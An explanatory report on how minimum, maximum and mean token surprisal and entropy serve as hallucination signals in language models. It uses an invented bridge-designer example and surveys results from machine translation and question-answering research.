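# Minimum, maximum and mean token uncertainty as signals of hallucination

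## Token probabilities, surprisal, entropy and the three ways to summarize them

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Each prediction consists of probabilities for the possible tokens. A token uncertainty score condenses the probabilities behind a sentence or a whole response into one number, and users can treat a high number as a warning that the text may be false. The score takes little extra computation because it needs only one response and the probabilities the model computed while producing it. Other methods look claims up in a database, or put the same question to the model many times and compare the answers.

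The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "hallucination" for generated text that is factually incorrect, especially when a model invents people or facts. The term also covers text that departs from a source it should follow, such as a summary that adds an event missing from the article. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they are fluent, so an invented date reads like a real one.

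A response of two hundred tokens has two hundred token probabilities. Researchers call summarizing them aggregation, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

### How a model writes one token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most common words are single tokens, while rarer names and long numbers often split into several. Other languages use more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens for the 12 words in the German title of one of Einstein's papers.

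A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever it has already written, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the words "So long and thanks for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" gets 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker.

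The token probability is the probability that the model gave to the token it actually produced. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response, then

$$p_t = P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The bar means "given", so each probability is conditional on all the earlier text, including the model's own mistakes. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model should give a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the text, a high probability to "Darwin". Each probability is for the next token, and a token can be improbable because the fact is doubtful or only because there were several good ways to phrase it.

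From here on, this report uses one example. Suppose a model writes "The bridge was designed by Karl Brandt and opened in 1937." The designer, the year and the probabilities below are all made up. The year takes two tokens.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| bridge | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| was | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| designed | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| by | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Karl | 0.08 | 2.53 |
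| Brandt | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| and | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| opened | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| in | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 37 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| full stop | 0.98 | 0.02 |

### Surprisal and entropy

The last column holds the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the token probability:

$$s_t = -\ln p_t.$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. Surprisal is 0.69 at a probability of one half, 2.30 at one tenth and 4.61 at one hundredth, so each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30.

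Logarithms keep the probability of a whole text from becoming too small to store. By the chain rule of probability, that probability is the product of the token probabilities, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, that a product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Adding logarithms avoids the problem. The thirteen surprisals above add up to 6.20, so the probability of the entire sentence is $e^{-6.20}$, about 0.002. The logarithms here are natural, as in the textbook. Base 2 would multiply every surprisal by 1.44 without changing how any two texts rank.

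Surprisal concerns the token that the model produced. Entropy concerns the whole set of alternatives at that position. It is the surprisal to expect before the choice, averaged over every token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ and weighted by probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p_t(w) \ln p_t(w).$$

For "So long and thanks for", the four probabilities give an entropy of 1.21. When "all" is added to the text, entropy falls to 0.71 because "the" is now much more likely than the other tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest when every token is equally likely, reaching about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

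Surprisal and entropy can differ widely at a single position. In the bridge sentence, "Karl" had a probability of 0.08, so its surprisal was 2.53, but the table doesn't show how the other 0.92 was distributed. If eleven other first names also had 0.08 each and one more had the remaining 0.04, the entropy would be 2.55. If "Otto" had the entire 0.92, the surprisal of "Karl" would still be 2.53, but the entropy would be only 0.28. In that case, the model strongly favoured "Otto" and the random draw happened to pick "Karl".

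Greedy decoding excludes the "Otto" case because it always takes the most probable token. Every alternative then has a surprisal at least as large as that of the chosen token, so the entropy, which is the probability-weighted average of all the surprisals, can't be smaller than the chosen token's surprisal. If greedy decoding chooses "Karl" with a probability of 0.08, the probability must be spread over at least thirteen tokens. How much the distinction matters in actual detectors has to be tested by experiment.

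### From many values to one score

The oldest habit is to average. The mean surprisal of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

Dividing by $T$ removes the length penalty that the plain sum imposes. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, far below the 0.002 of the bridge sentence, even though each token was likely. Its mean surprisal is 0.105, compared with $6.20 / 13 = 0.477$ for the bridge sentence. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same average, without the minus sign, under the name length-normalized scoring.

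Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, $e^{\bar{s}}$. For the bridge it is 1.61, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 1.61 equally likely tokens at each step. Because the exponential function is increasing, perplexity and mean surprisal rank any set of texts in the same order, so they are equivalent as detectors. Some researchers also use the word for a single position. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), "token-level perplexity" measures how unexpected one token was, with no averaging.

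Taking the logarithm before averaging changes the result. The arithmetic mean of the thirteen probabilities in the bridge sentence is 0.76, which looks high. The mean surprisal corresponds to their geometric mean, $e^{-0.477} = 0.62$, which a few tiny values lower much more than they lower the arithmetic mean.

A different rule throws away everything except the worst token. The minimum token probability is

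$$p_{\min} = \min_{t} \, p_t ,$$

and it is the same signal as the maximum surprisal:

$$\max_t s_t = \max_t (-\ln p_t) = -\ln p_{\min}.$$

The negative logarithm always falls as the probability rises, so the token with the smallest probability has the largest surprisal. In the bridge sentence that token is "Karl", with a probability of 0.08 and a surprisal of 2.53. Both a low minimum probability and a high maximum surprisal signal risk.

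The last rule also keeps a single position, but picks it by entropy:

$$H_{\max} = \max_t H_t .$$

The maximum token entropy is the entropy at the position where the model's probability was most spread out, regardless of which token it produced there. It can't be calculated for the bridge example from the table, which gives only the probabilities of the tokens produced. Researchers also average the entropies over all positions to get the mean token entropy.

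Comparing the bridge sentence with a true one shows how the mean and maximum differ. Suppose the true sentence also has thirteen tokens, each with a probability of 0.62. No real sentence is so uniform, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. Each token's surprisal is 0.478, so the mean and maximum are both 0.478. The false bridge sentence has almost the same mean, 0.477, because averaging dilutes its two very unlikely tokens among eleven likelier ones. Its maximum is 2.53, so any threshold on maximum surprisal between 0.478 and 2.53 flags the false sentence but not the true one.

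The example is constructed to favour the maximum. If the true sentence contained one unusual but harmless word with probability 0.05, the maximum would flag that sentence ahead of the bridge.

Research papers use different names for these scores. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) defines the average and the maximum of both surprisal and entropy as baselines for its detector. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the names PPL, for perplexity, and Min-P. *HD-NDEs* (2025) includes only the two averages, which it calls AvgProb and AvgEnt.

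| Score | Manakul and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | *HD-NDEs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | Avg(−log p) | PPL, normalized G-NLL | AvgProb |
| Maximum surprisal, or minimum token probability | Max(−log p) | Min-P | none |
| Mean token entropy | Avg(H) | Mean Token Entropy | AvgEnt |
| Maximum token entropy | Max(H) | none | none |

Manakul and colleagues score each sentence separately, whereas Qiao and colleagues score whole responses. The formulas differ only in the range of $t$, but a maximum over a long response is more likely to include an odd token than a maximum over a sentence.

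### What a detector must be able to see

All of these scores are grey-box methods, which use a model's output probabilities but none of its internal states. Manakul and colleagues distinguish these from white-box methods, which need the internal states, and black-box methods, which need only the text. Their own detector is black-box. When they wrote, ChatGPT did not give users token probabilities, so users could not compute grey-box scores for it.

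Qiao and colleagues sort detectors by what they require, which shows that there are two levels of grey-box access. Mean surprisal and minimum token probability need only the probability of the token produced at each position. Entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return far fewer. Manakul and colleagues computed their entropies from only the five most probable tokens. This shortcut is least accurate at the uncertain positions. In the example above, where twelve first names had a probability of 0.08 each, five of them contribute only 1.01 to an entropy of 2.55.

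Sometimes the token probabilities are missing because nobody saved them or because another model wrote the text. Teacher forcing can compute probabilities for the finished text. A program feeds the text to a model and, at each position, records the probability the model gives to the actual next token, even if the model would have chosen a different one. If the same model wrote the text from the same prompt, this recovers the original token probabilities. If a different model wrote it, the probabilities measure the uncertainty of the model scoring the text, not the one that wrote it.

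Qiao and colleagues used teacher forcing to run 847 published responses through three models, which gave each response three sets of probabilities. Manakul and colleagues similarly used LLaMA, whose probabilities they could see in full, as what they call a proxy for GPT-3, the model that had written their texts.

### How researchers grade the scores

Researchers test whether a score detects errors by measuring how well it separates texts already labeled right from texts labeled wrong. A threshold would turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction, but the two usual measures don't require choosing one.

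AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Three wrong texts and four right ones make twelve pairs, so if the wrong text has the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the right text gets the higher risk score more often than the wrong one. On the bridge sentence and its true companion alone, maximum surprisal would get 100% and mean surprisal 0%, because the bridge sentence's mean is 0.477 and its companion's is 0.478. Two sentences are too few to evaluate either measure, but they show that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gap. Perplexity and mean surprisal put texts in the same order, so their AUROCs are always identical, and Qiao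 and colleagues report them in a single row.

AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes in one number how precision trades off against recall as the flagging threshold changes. Precision is the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of all texts that should have been flagged that actually were. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

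An AUC-PR means little without the score that guessing would get, which equals the share of texts in the class the detector is looking for. Manakul and colleagues had people check 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, and the checkers found 1,392 wholly or partly false. Guessing therefore scores 72.96 at finding the false sentences and 27.04 at finding the 516 accurate ones. An AUC-PR of 75 would be barely better than guessing on the false sentences but very good on the accurate ones.

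## The mean and how it hides a short error

Mean surprisal treats a text as a single event. It equals

$$\bar{s} = -\frac{1}{T}\ln P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x),$$

the negative log-probability of the response divided by its number of tokens. It measures how predictable the text was as a whole, per token. The bridge sentence would get the same 0.477 if one token carried all its surprisal or if every token carried an equal share.

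Developers train language models to minimize this same quantity on the training text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason perplexity predicts the quality of a model's output on familiar kinds of input. Perplexity remains a standard point of comparison, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it among its baselines.

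### The normalized product

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is also called the normalized product, because it is the $T$-th root of their product:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = e^{-\bar{s}}.$$

It always falls when mean surprisal rises, so it ranks texts exactly as mean surprisal and perplexity do.

The arithmetic mean of token probabilities can rank sentences differently from the normalized product and mean surprisal. For example, a thirteen-token sentence might have a probability of 0.70 at every token. The bridge sentence looks more confident than that sentence on the arithmetic mean (0.76 against 0.70), but less confident on the normalized product (0.62 against 0.70) and on mean surprisal (0.477 against 0.357, where higher means less confident).

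The two means differ because very small probabilities lower the normalized product much more than the arithmetic mean. If the probability of "Karl" fell tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.008, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.758 to 0.753, while the normalized product would fall from 0.62 to 0.52.

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva et al., 2020) illustrates what averaging loses with two pairs of word probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9 against 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs have a mean of 0.5, but only the first contains a very doubtful word. Averaging log probabilities instead separates these pairs, since their normalized products are 0.30 and 0.50. But it doesn't separate 0.1 and 0.9 from 0.3 and 0.3, which have the same normalized product.

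### How length dilutes an error

Take a text of $T$ tokens with a mean surprisal of $b$, and make one token more surprising by an amount $\Delta$. The new mean is

$$\frac{Tb + \Delta}{T} = b + \frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

A single token's excess surprisal raises the mean by that excess divided by the number of tokens in the text. If several tokens are unusually surprising, the mean rises by the sum of their excesses divided by the same number.

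If the bridge sentence appears in a passage of 130 tokens, and each of the other 117 tokens has a surprisal of 0.1 (a probability of about 0.90), the total surprisal is $11.7 + 6.20 = 17.9$ and the mean is 0.138. If the bridge sentence were as predictable as the rest, the mean would be 0.100, so the invented designer and the doubtful year together add 0.038 to the mean. The maximum surprisal is still 2.53, as it was for the sentence alone.

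A gap of 0.038 is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between texts. The same rise would occur if every token in the passage had a probability of 0.871 instead of 0.905. A passage on a slightly less familiar subject could differ by that much and contain no factual errors.

Greedy decoding limits how much one token can raise the mean. It always picks the most probable token, which in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so its surprisal can't exceed 10.8 nats. One token can therefore raise the mean of a 130-token text by at most 0.083, however uncertain the model's prediction was.

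Dilution also makes means hard to compare between texts of different lengths. Suppose a user asks only for the designer's name and the model replies "Karl Brandt", with the same two probabilities as before. The mean surprisal is 1.52 for this reply, 0.477 for the thirteen-token sentence and 0.138 for the long passage, although all three contain the same invented name. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the reply and the sentence but miss the passage.

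Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied systems in which a small model answers easy questions and passes hard ones to a larger model, using its own uncertainty to decide which are hard. They found that using total surprisal tends to pass on long answers whatever their quality, while dividing by length can over-correct and pass on short answers instead. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) still includes the undivided product of token probabilities among its baselines, and that score has the same bias as total surprisal.

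Gupta and colleagues consider the loss of detail the more basic fault, and it affects both the sum and the average. In their example of a French-to-English translation, most tokens were highly predictable and a few were very uncertain, but the total still made the output look fairly safe. They note that in factual question answering, a model may be rightly confident in articles and other grammatical words, but the tokens that matter are the ones that name something.

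### Early uses in machine translation

Machine translation researchers were averaging log-probabilities long before anyone applied them to chatbots. They used the average to estimate how good a translation was when they had no human translation to compare it with.

*Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure* (Quirk, 2004) describes work with a Microsoft system that produced no translation probabilities. Quirk used a separate trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to compute the perplexity of both the source sentence and the translation. He gave a classifier these two values and many other features, including sentence length and how well the training data covered the text. With human ratings of only 350 sentences, a linear regression reached an AUROC of 83% at picking out good translations. The result doesn't show how much perplexity contributed.

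Quirk preferred to score whole sentences because one badly translated word "is not necessarily indicative of overall translation quality". That was a sound reason to give a single word little weight when judging overall quality, but it is a poor one when the purpose is to catch a wrong name.

Raybaud, Langlois and Smaïli (2011), in *"This sentence is wrong." Detecting errors in machine-translated sentences*, also used a trigram model and tested how well the normalized product alone separated usable translations from unusable ones. Its equal error rate was 41.7%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, 41.7% of the bad translations were accepted and 41.7% of the good ones were rejected. Guessing gives 50%. Combining the score with other features lowered the rate to 29.0%.

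A trigram model scores a translation without using the source sentence, so it measures little beyond fluency. Neural translation systems give each word a probability that does depend on the source. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged these log-probabilities, which gives mean surprisal with the sign reversed, and compared the result with professional translators' ratings of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs. The correlation was 0.65 for Romanian to English but only 0.21 for English to German, where nearly all the translations were good, leaving little difference to detect. In five of the six pairs, the average, a by-product of translation, correlated better with the ratings than PredEst, a system trained on 7,000 rated translations per pair. A stronger trained system, built on the language model BERT, did better than the average in all six.

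Fomicheva and colleagues also found dilution in practice. They compared two translations from Estonian, one rated 62 out of 100 and the other rated 1. The translations' mean surprisals were 0.50 and 0.48, respectively, so the worse translation looked slightly safer. Its common function words had very high probabilities, which offset the low probabilities of its content words in the mean. The standard deviation of the log-probabilities keeps some of the variation that the mean hides. It correlated better with the ratings than the mean did in three of the six language pairs and worse in the other three.

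### When averaging is the right choice

Averaging works well when the whole text has gone wrong. Suppose every token in a faulty text is more surprising by a small amount $d$. The mean then rises by $d$ at any length, while harmless variation between tokens increasingly cancels out as the text gets longer. If that variation is independent between tokens and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean over $T$ tokens has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $d\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, which grows with length. If the fault is confined to a few tokens with a total excess of $\Delta$, the mean rises by only $\Delta/T$, and the ratio is $\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, which shrinks with length.

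The table below quantifies this for $\sigma = 0.5$. The confined fault is the bridge sentence, whose total excess over a background of 0.1 per token is 4.90. The spread-out fault adds 0.1 to every token. Assuming the means of faulty and sound texts follow normal distributions of equal width, AUROC is $\Phi(z/\sqrt{2})$, where $z$ is the signal and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

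| Length in tokens | AUROC of the mean, confined fault | AUROC of the mean, spread-out fault |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 97% | 69% |
| 130 | 73% | 95% |
| 1,300 | 58% | nearly 100% |

In real texts, some subjects are harder to predict from beginning to end. This variation doesn't average out over a longer text, so both columns are optimistic for long texts. The opposite trends don't depend on the exact numbers.

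Some machine translation errors affect the whole output. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied translations from German that were detached from their source. One German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Professional translators labeled 3,415 suspicious translations and found 294 hallucinations of this general kind, including some that kept repeating the same words. Length-normalized log-probability, which is the mean log-probability of the output's tokens, was the best detector that needed no human reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that compares the output with such a reference.

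This is good evidence for averaging, but only for a particular kind of error. Guerreiro and colleagues classed mistranslated names and dates as ordinary translation errors, not as hallucinations, so the study didn't test the mean on the kind of mistake that dilution hides. They also didn't try the minimum token probability. The translators labeled only sentences that at least one of the competing methods had picked out, which leaves out any hallucination that all of them missed. And in a sample of 200 translations that the mean had flagged, a third were correct.

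Averaging also helps when surprising tokens are often harmless. Suppose one harmless token in a hundred has a surprisal above 2.53, perhaps because it begins a rare but correct surname. A correct sentence of thirteen tokens then has a 12% chance of containing at least one such token, and a correct passage of 130 tokens has a 73% chance. Ranking by the maximum would place most such passages as riskier than the one with the invented designer. Each of these tokens adds only about 0.02 to the passage's mean. This may partly explain why the mean did better than the minimum token probability on the long responses that Qiao and colleagues tested.

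Even an error spread over many tokens raises the mean only if the model gives those tokens lower probabilities, and on unfamiliar material it may not. Ren and colleagues trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and had people rate its summaries. They compared perplexity with the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.256 for summaries of BBC articles and 0.068 for summaries of casual dialogues. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which were also new to the model, tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

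## Why one surprising token can mark an invented name or number

In the bridge sentence, "Karl" and "37" account for 75% of the total surprisal, which is why averaging hides them. Those probabilities are made up, so we still need to show why a real model would produce this pattern and whether real models do.

### Where a sentence leaves a choice open

Grammar and common phrasing make most of a sentence easy to predict. After "The bridge was designed", nearly every writer continues with "by", and a model trained on millions of such sentences gives "by" a probability near 1 even if it has no information about this particular bridge. But thousands of names could grammatically come next, and only information about the bridge can narrow them down. If the training text contained little of that information, the model spreads its probability over many names, and most of the factual uncertainty in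 the sentence falls on the token where the name begins.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report that token entropy in question answering is close to zero at most steps and spikes at a few, which they call commitment steps. In one answer, a Qwen model settled on Britain as the subject at an early spike and chose the name "Nicola" at a later one. The tokens in between followed almost automatically.

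*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that high entropy is also limited to a minority of tokens in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analyzes 45.9 million tokens, and the 60% with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. But the high-entropy tokens in that analysis were mainly transition words. In reasoning text, the model is often uncertain about which step to take next, so a spike in entropy doesn't have to involve a fact.

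In biographies, factual errors tend to occur in names and numbers. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units and labeled each one true or false. False units contained 36.2% of the numbers and 30.9% of the proper nouns, but only 11.7% of prepositions and similar words. People's names were an exception at 13.4%, probably because each prompt supplied the subject's name.

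### The chain rule and the rest of a name

Let $c$ stand for the prompt and everything up to "designed by". The chain rule splits the probability of the whole name into two factors:

$$P(\text{Karl Brandt} \mid c) = P(\text{Karl} \mid c)\; P(\text{Brandt} \mid c, \text{Karl}) = 0.08 \times 0.60 = 0.048.$$

Before the model wrote "Karl", the name "Karl Brandt" had less than a 5% chance. One token later, "Brandt" has a probability of 0.60, although the model has received no new information about the bridge. Rearranging the equation shows where the increase comes from:

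$$P(\text{Brandt} \mid c, \text{Karl}) = \frac{P(\text{Karl Brandt} \mid c)}{P(\text{Karl} \mid c)} = \frac{0.048}{0.08}.$$

The denominator covers only continuations that begin with "Karl", so the surname is compared only with the surnames of other Karls, and designers with other first names are excluded. If the model gave probability only to "Brandt" after "Karl", the surname's probability would be 1 and its surprisal 0, however uncertain "Karl" had been.

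Suppose the true designer was Emil Vogt, and the model gave "Emil" a probability of 0.08 and then "Vogt" 0.60. Sampling those two tokens would have produced a true sentence with the same token probabilities as the false one. The surname's probability measures how well the two names go together and is no evidence about who designed the bridge.

A first name can strongly predict a surname even with no other context. According to *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), the early model GPT-2 gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43 when the entire text so far is "Taylor". The next tokens listed, "is" and "Hall", each have a probability of about 0.02.

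When a surname splits into several tokens, the later pieces usually add little surprisal. If a tokenizer cut "Brandt" into "Br" and "andt", the model might assign them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.97. The name's total surprisal would still be 3.04, because by the chain rule the probabilities of the pieces multiply to the probability of the whole surname. The mean over the name would fall from 1.52 to 1.01, while the maximum would stay at 2.53, the surprisal of "Karl".

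The maximum depends somewhat on how the text divides the name. An index might list the designer as "Brandt, Karl". If the model connected no other first name with "Brandt" and its probabilities were consistent between the two orders, "Brandt" would have a surprisal of 3.04 and "Karl" a surprisal of 0. When a name has $n$ tokens and a total surprisal of $S$, its largest surprisal lies between $S/n$ and $S$. It equals $S$ when one token has all the surprisal, and $S/n$ when every token has the same surprisal.

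The pattern breaks down with common first names. Yeom and colleagues describe a case where the right answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine". "Adam" fits both men, so the answer depended on the surname.

### Why later digits can stay open

In the bridge sentence, the year differs from the name because its later token is the doubtful one: "19" has a probability of 0.90 and "37" only 0.12. Choosing "19" takes little information about the bridge because it fixes only the century. Any two digits after "19" make a real year, whereas most surnames after "Karl" would name an unfamiliar person. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so a probability of 0.12 for "37" means that at least nine endings were possible.

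Which token is uncertain depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025), which tests how models handle dates, reports that Llama 3 and the GPT models typically use three-digit pieces, OLMo uses two-digit pieces, and Qwen and Gemma use single digits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1337, which GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into "133" and "7".

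To see the effect on "1937", suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 to years beginning with 1, 0.90 to the 1900s, 0.72 to the 1930s and 0.108 to 1937 itself. These figures match the bridge table, since $0.90 \times 0.12 = 0.108$.

| Tokens | Probabilities | Surprisals | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 37 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.11, 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.11 |
| 193, 7 | 0.72, 0.15 | 0.33, 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.11 |
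| 1, 9, 3, 7 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.22, 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.56 |

The year's total surprisal is 2.23 in all three rows, and most of it comes from the last token. Splitting the year into single digits halves the mean but lowers the maximum only from 2.12 to 1.90.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* addresses the same problem in training a detector. The training labels cover whole phrases, such as "born in 2002", in which perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Rewarding a high score on every token would teach the detector to flag "born in" as an error. The method therefore shifts during training towards rewarding a high score on at least one token in the phrase, and it uses the highest token score as the score for each name or date.

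Arithmetic offers an extreme case of uncertainty about a single digit. *Tokenization counts* (2024) studied how language models calculate. On one type of problem, the model was choosing among ten possible tokens for the second part of its answer. It got the tens and ones digits right but seemed to guess the hundreds digit. It was just as unsure when its answer was correct. With other ways of splitting digits into tokens, its entropy on correct answers was only about 0.03.

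### Evidence from inside hallucinated spans

If the chain-rule account is correct, a token score should detect the beginning of an invented passage much better than the rest of it. Snel and Oh (2025) tested this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that answer questions, summarize texts or turn data into prose. Annotators have marked the hallucinated spans in these responses, which are runs of consecutive tokens that are false or unsupported. Snel and Oh recomputed the output scores behind each response for four models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

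They then grouped tokens by their position in a span and measured how well several scores separated each group from the tokens outside the spans. For first tokens, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC close to 80% in all four models. For later tokens, the AUROC of every score was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Entropy separated first tokens from later ones most clearly.

This directly supports using the extreme value of a span instead of its mean, since a mean would mix one informative token with five or more that are close to noise. But the 80% comes from pooling all responses, and the figure varied widely when computed for single responses. The comparison group is also weak, because it consists of all the tokens outside the spans, many of which are grammatical words or word endings. The first token of a true name is hard to predict too, so part of the 80% may come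 from spans starting at names and numbers, not from their being false. Snel and Oh checked that the pattern was absent from error-free text, but they sorted those tokens by position in the response, not by position in a name.

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same drop in probability. Liu and colleagues used the model Flan-T5 XL, with teacher forcing, to score summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported spans. The first token of a hallucinated span had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens that weren't hallucinated. The spread around these averages was wide, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noisy annotation and some unnatural summaries. Other, mostly older models had written the summaries, so the figures reflect Flan-T5's uncertainty rather than that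 of the models that wrote them.

Liu and colleagues then used the drop to prevent errors. In their example, a model summarizes a document about someone who lives with a dog. After "I live", "in" is slightly more likely than "with". But the document mentions no place, so after "in" every next token has a probability below 0.2. Their method treats this as a warning, deletes "in" and continues "with my dog". The uncertainty appeared one token after the choice that caused it, because "in" was itself a likely word but the document supported nothing that could follow it.

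With a threshold of 0.2, this procedure raised the faithfulness of Flan-T5's greedy summaries on all three news collections tested. Scores from AlignScore, a trained model that rates a summary's agreement with its source, rose from 0.765 to 0.821 on Newsroom and from 0.840 to 0.869 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The gain suggests that many of the flagged tokens marked problems with faithfulness, but it doesn't show what share of them did.

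The spike also appears in newer measurements, which show what follows it. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), average entropy across 1,136 hallucinated spans rises modestly from 1.18 to 1.66 at the first token. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models of several sizes write long factual answers and located the first unsupported claim in each. Entropy spiked there, and the spike halved in less than one token. The gap between each model's probabilities and those of a larger model reading the same text took three to five tokens to halve, so the larger model still disagreed after the smaller one's own probabilities looked normal again.

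Errors often follow other errors. A text that has credited the bridge to Karl Brandt may go on to invent his birthplace and his earlier bridges. In Chakrabarti's data, 10,900 unsupported claims came straight after another unsupported claim, compared with 2,858 initial ones. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims. The rapid fall in token entropy suggests that scores based on a single response would also be lower on these claims. The maximum over a whole passage still includes the original spike, but a detector that scores each sentence separately could flag the sentence that names Brandt and miss the invented details after it.

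### Scoring only the first token of an answer

When a response is just a short answer, the simplest way to use this pattern is to look at its first token and ignore the rest. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, find the first token with real content by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy $H$. First-token confidence is

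$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

The confidence is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. In the earlier example with twelve first names at 0.08 and one at 0.04, $H$ is 2.55 and the confidence is 0.45. In the example where "Otto" had 0.92 and "Karl" had the rest, the confidence is 0.94.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were told to use as few words as possible and answered with greedy decoding. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. Gabriel and Wang compared the score with semantic agreement, a method that samples ten more answers to each question and counts how many mean the same as the first.

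| Collection | First-token confidence, AUROC | Semantic agreement, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 87.5% | 83.9% |
| TriviaQA | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Both | 82.0% | 79.3% |

First-token confidence was significantly better than semantic agreement in three of the six model-dataset pairs, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching, though first-token confidence needs only about one eleventh of the generation compute. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by an average of only 2.1 points over first-token confidence alone. Much of the disagreement across ten sampled answers was therefore already visible in the first token's probability distribution.

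They didn't compare the score with mean surprisal or the minimum token probability, so the result doesn't show that the first token is a better signal than the least likely one. There is reason to expect that it sometimes isn't. If a user asks when the bridge opened and the model replies "1937", the first token is "19". When the model gives "19" a probability of 0.90 and "18" the remaining 0.10, the entropy is 0.33 and first-token confidence is 0.93, although the year is close to a guess. The maximum surprisal of the same answer is 2.12, on "37".

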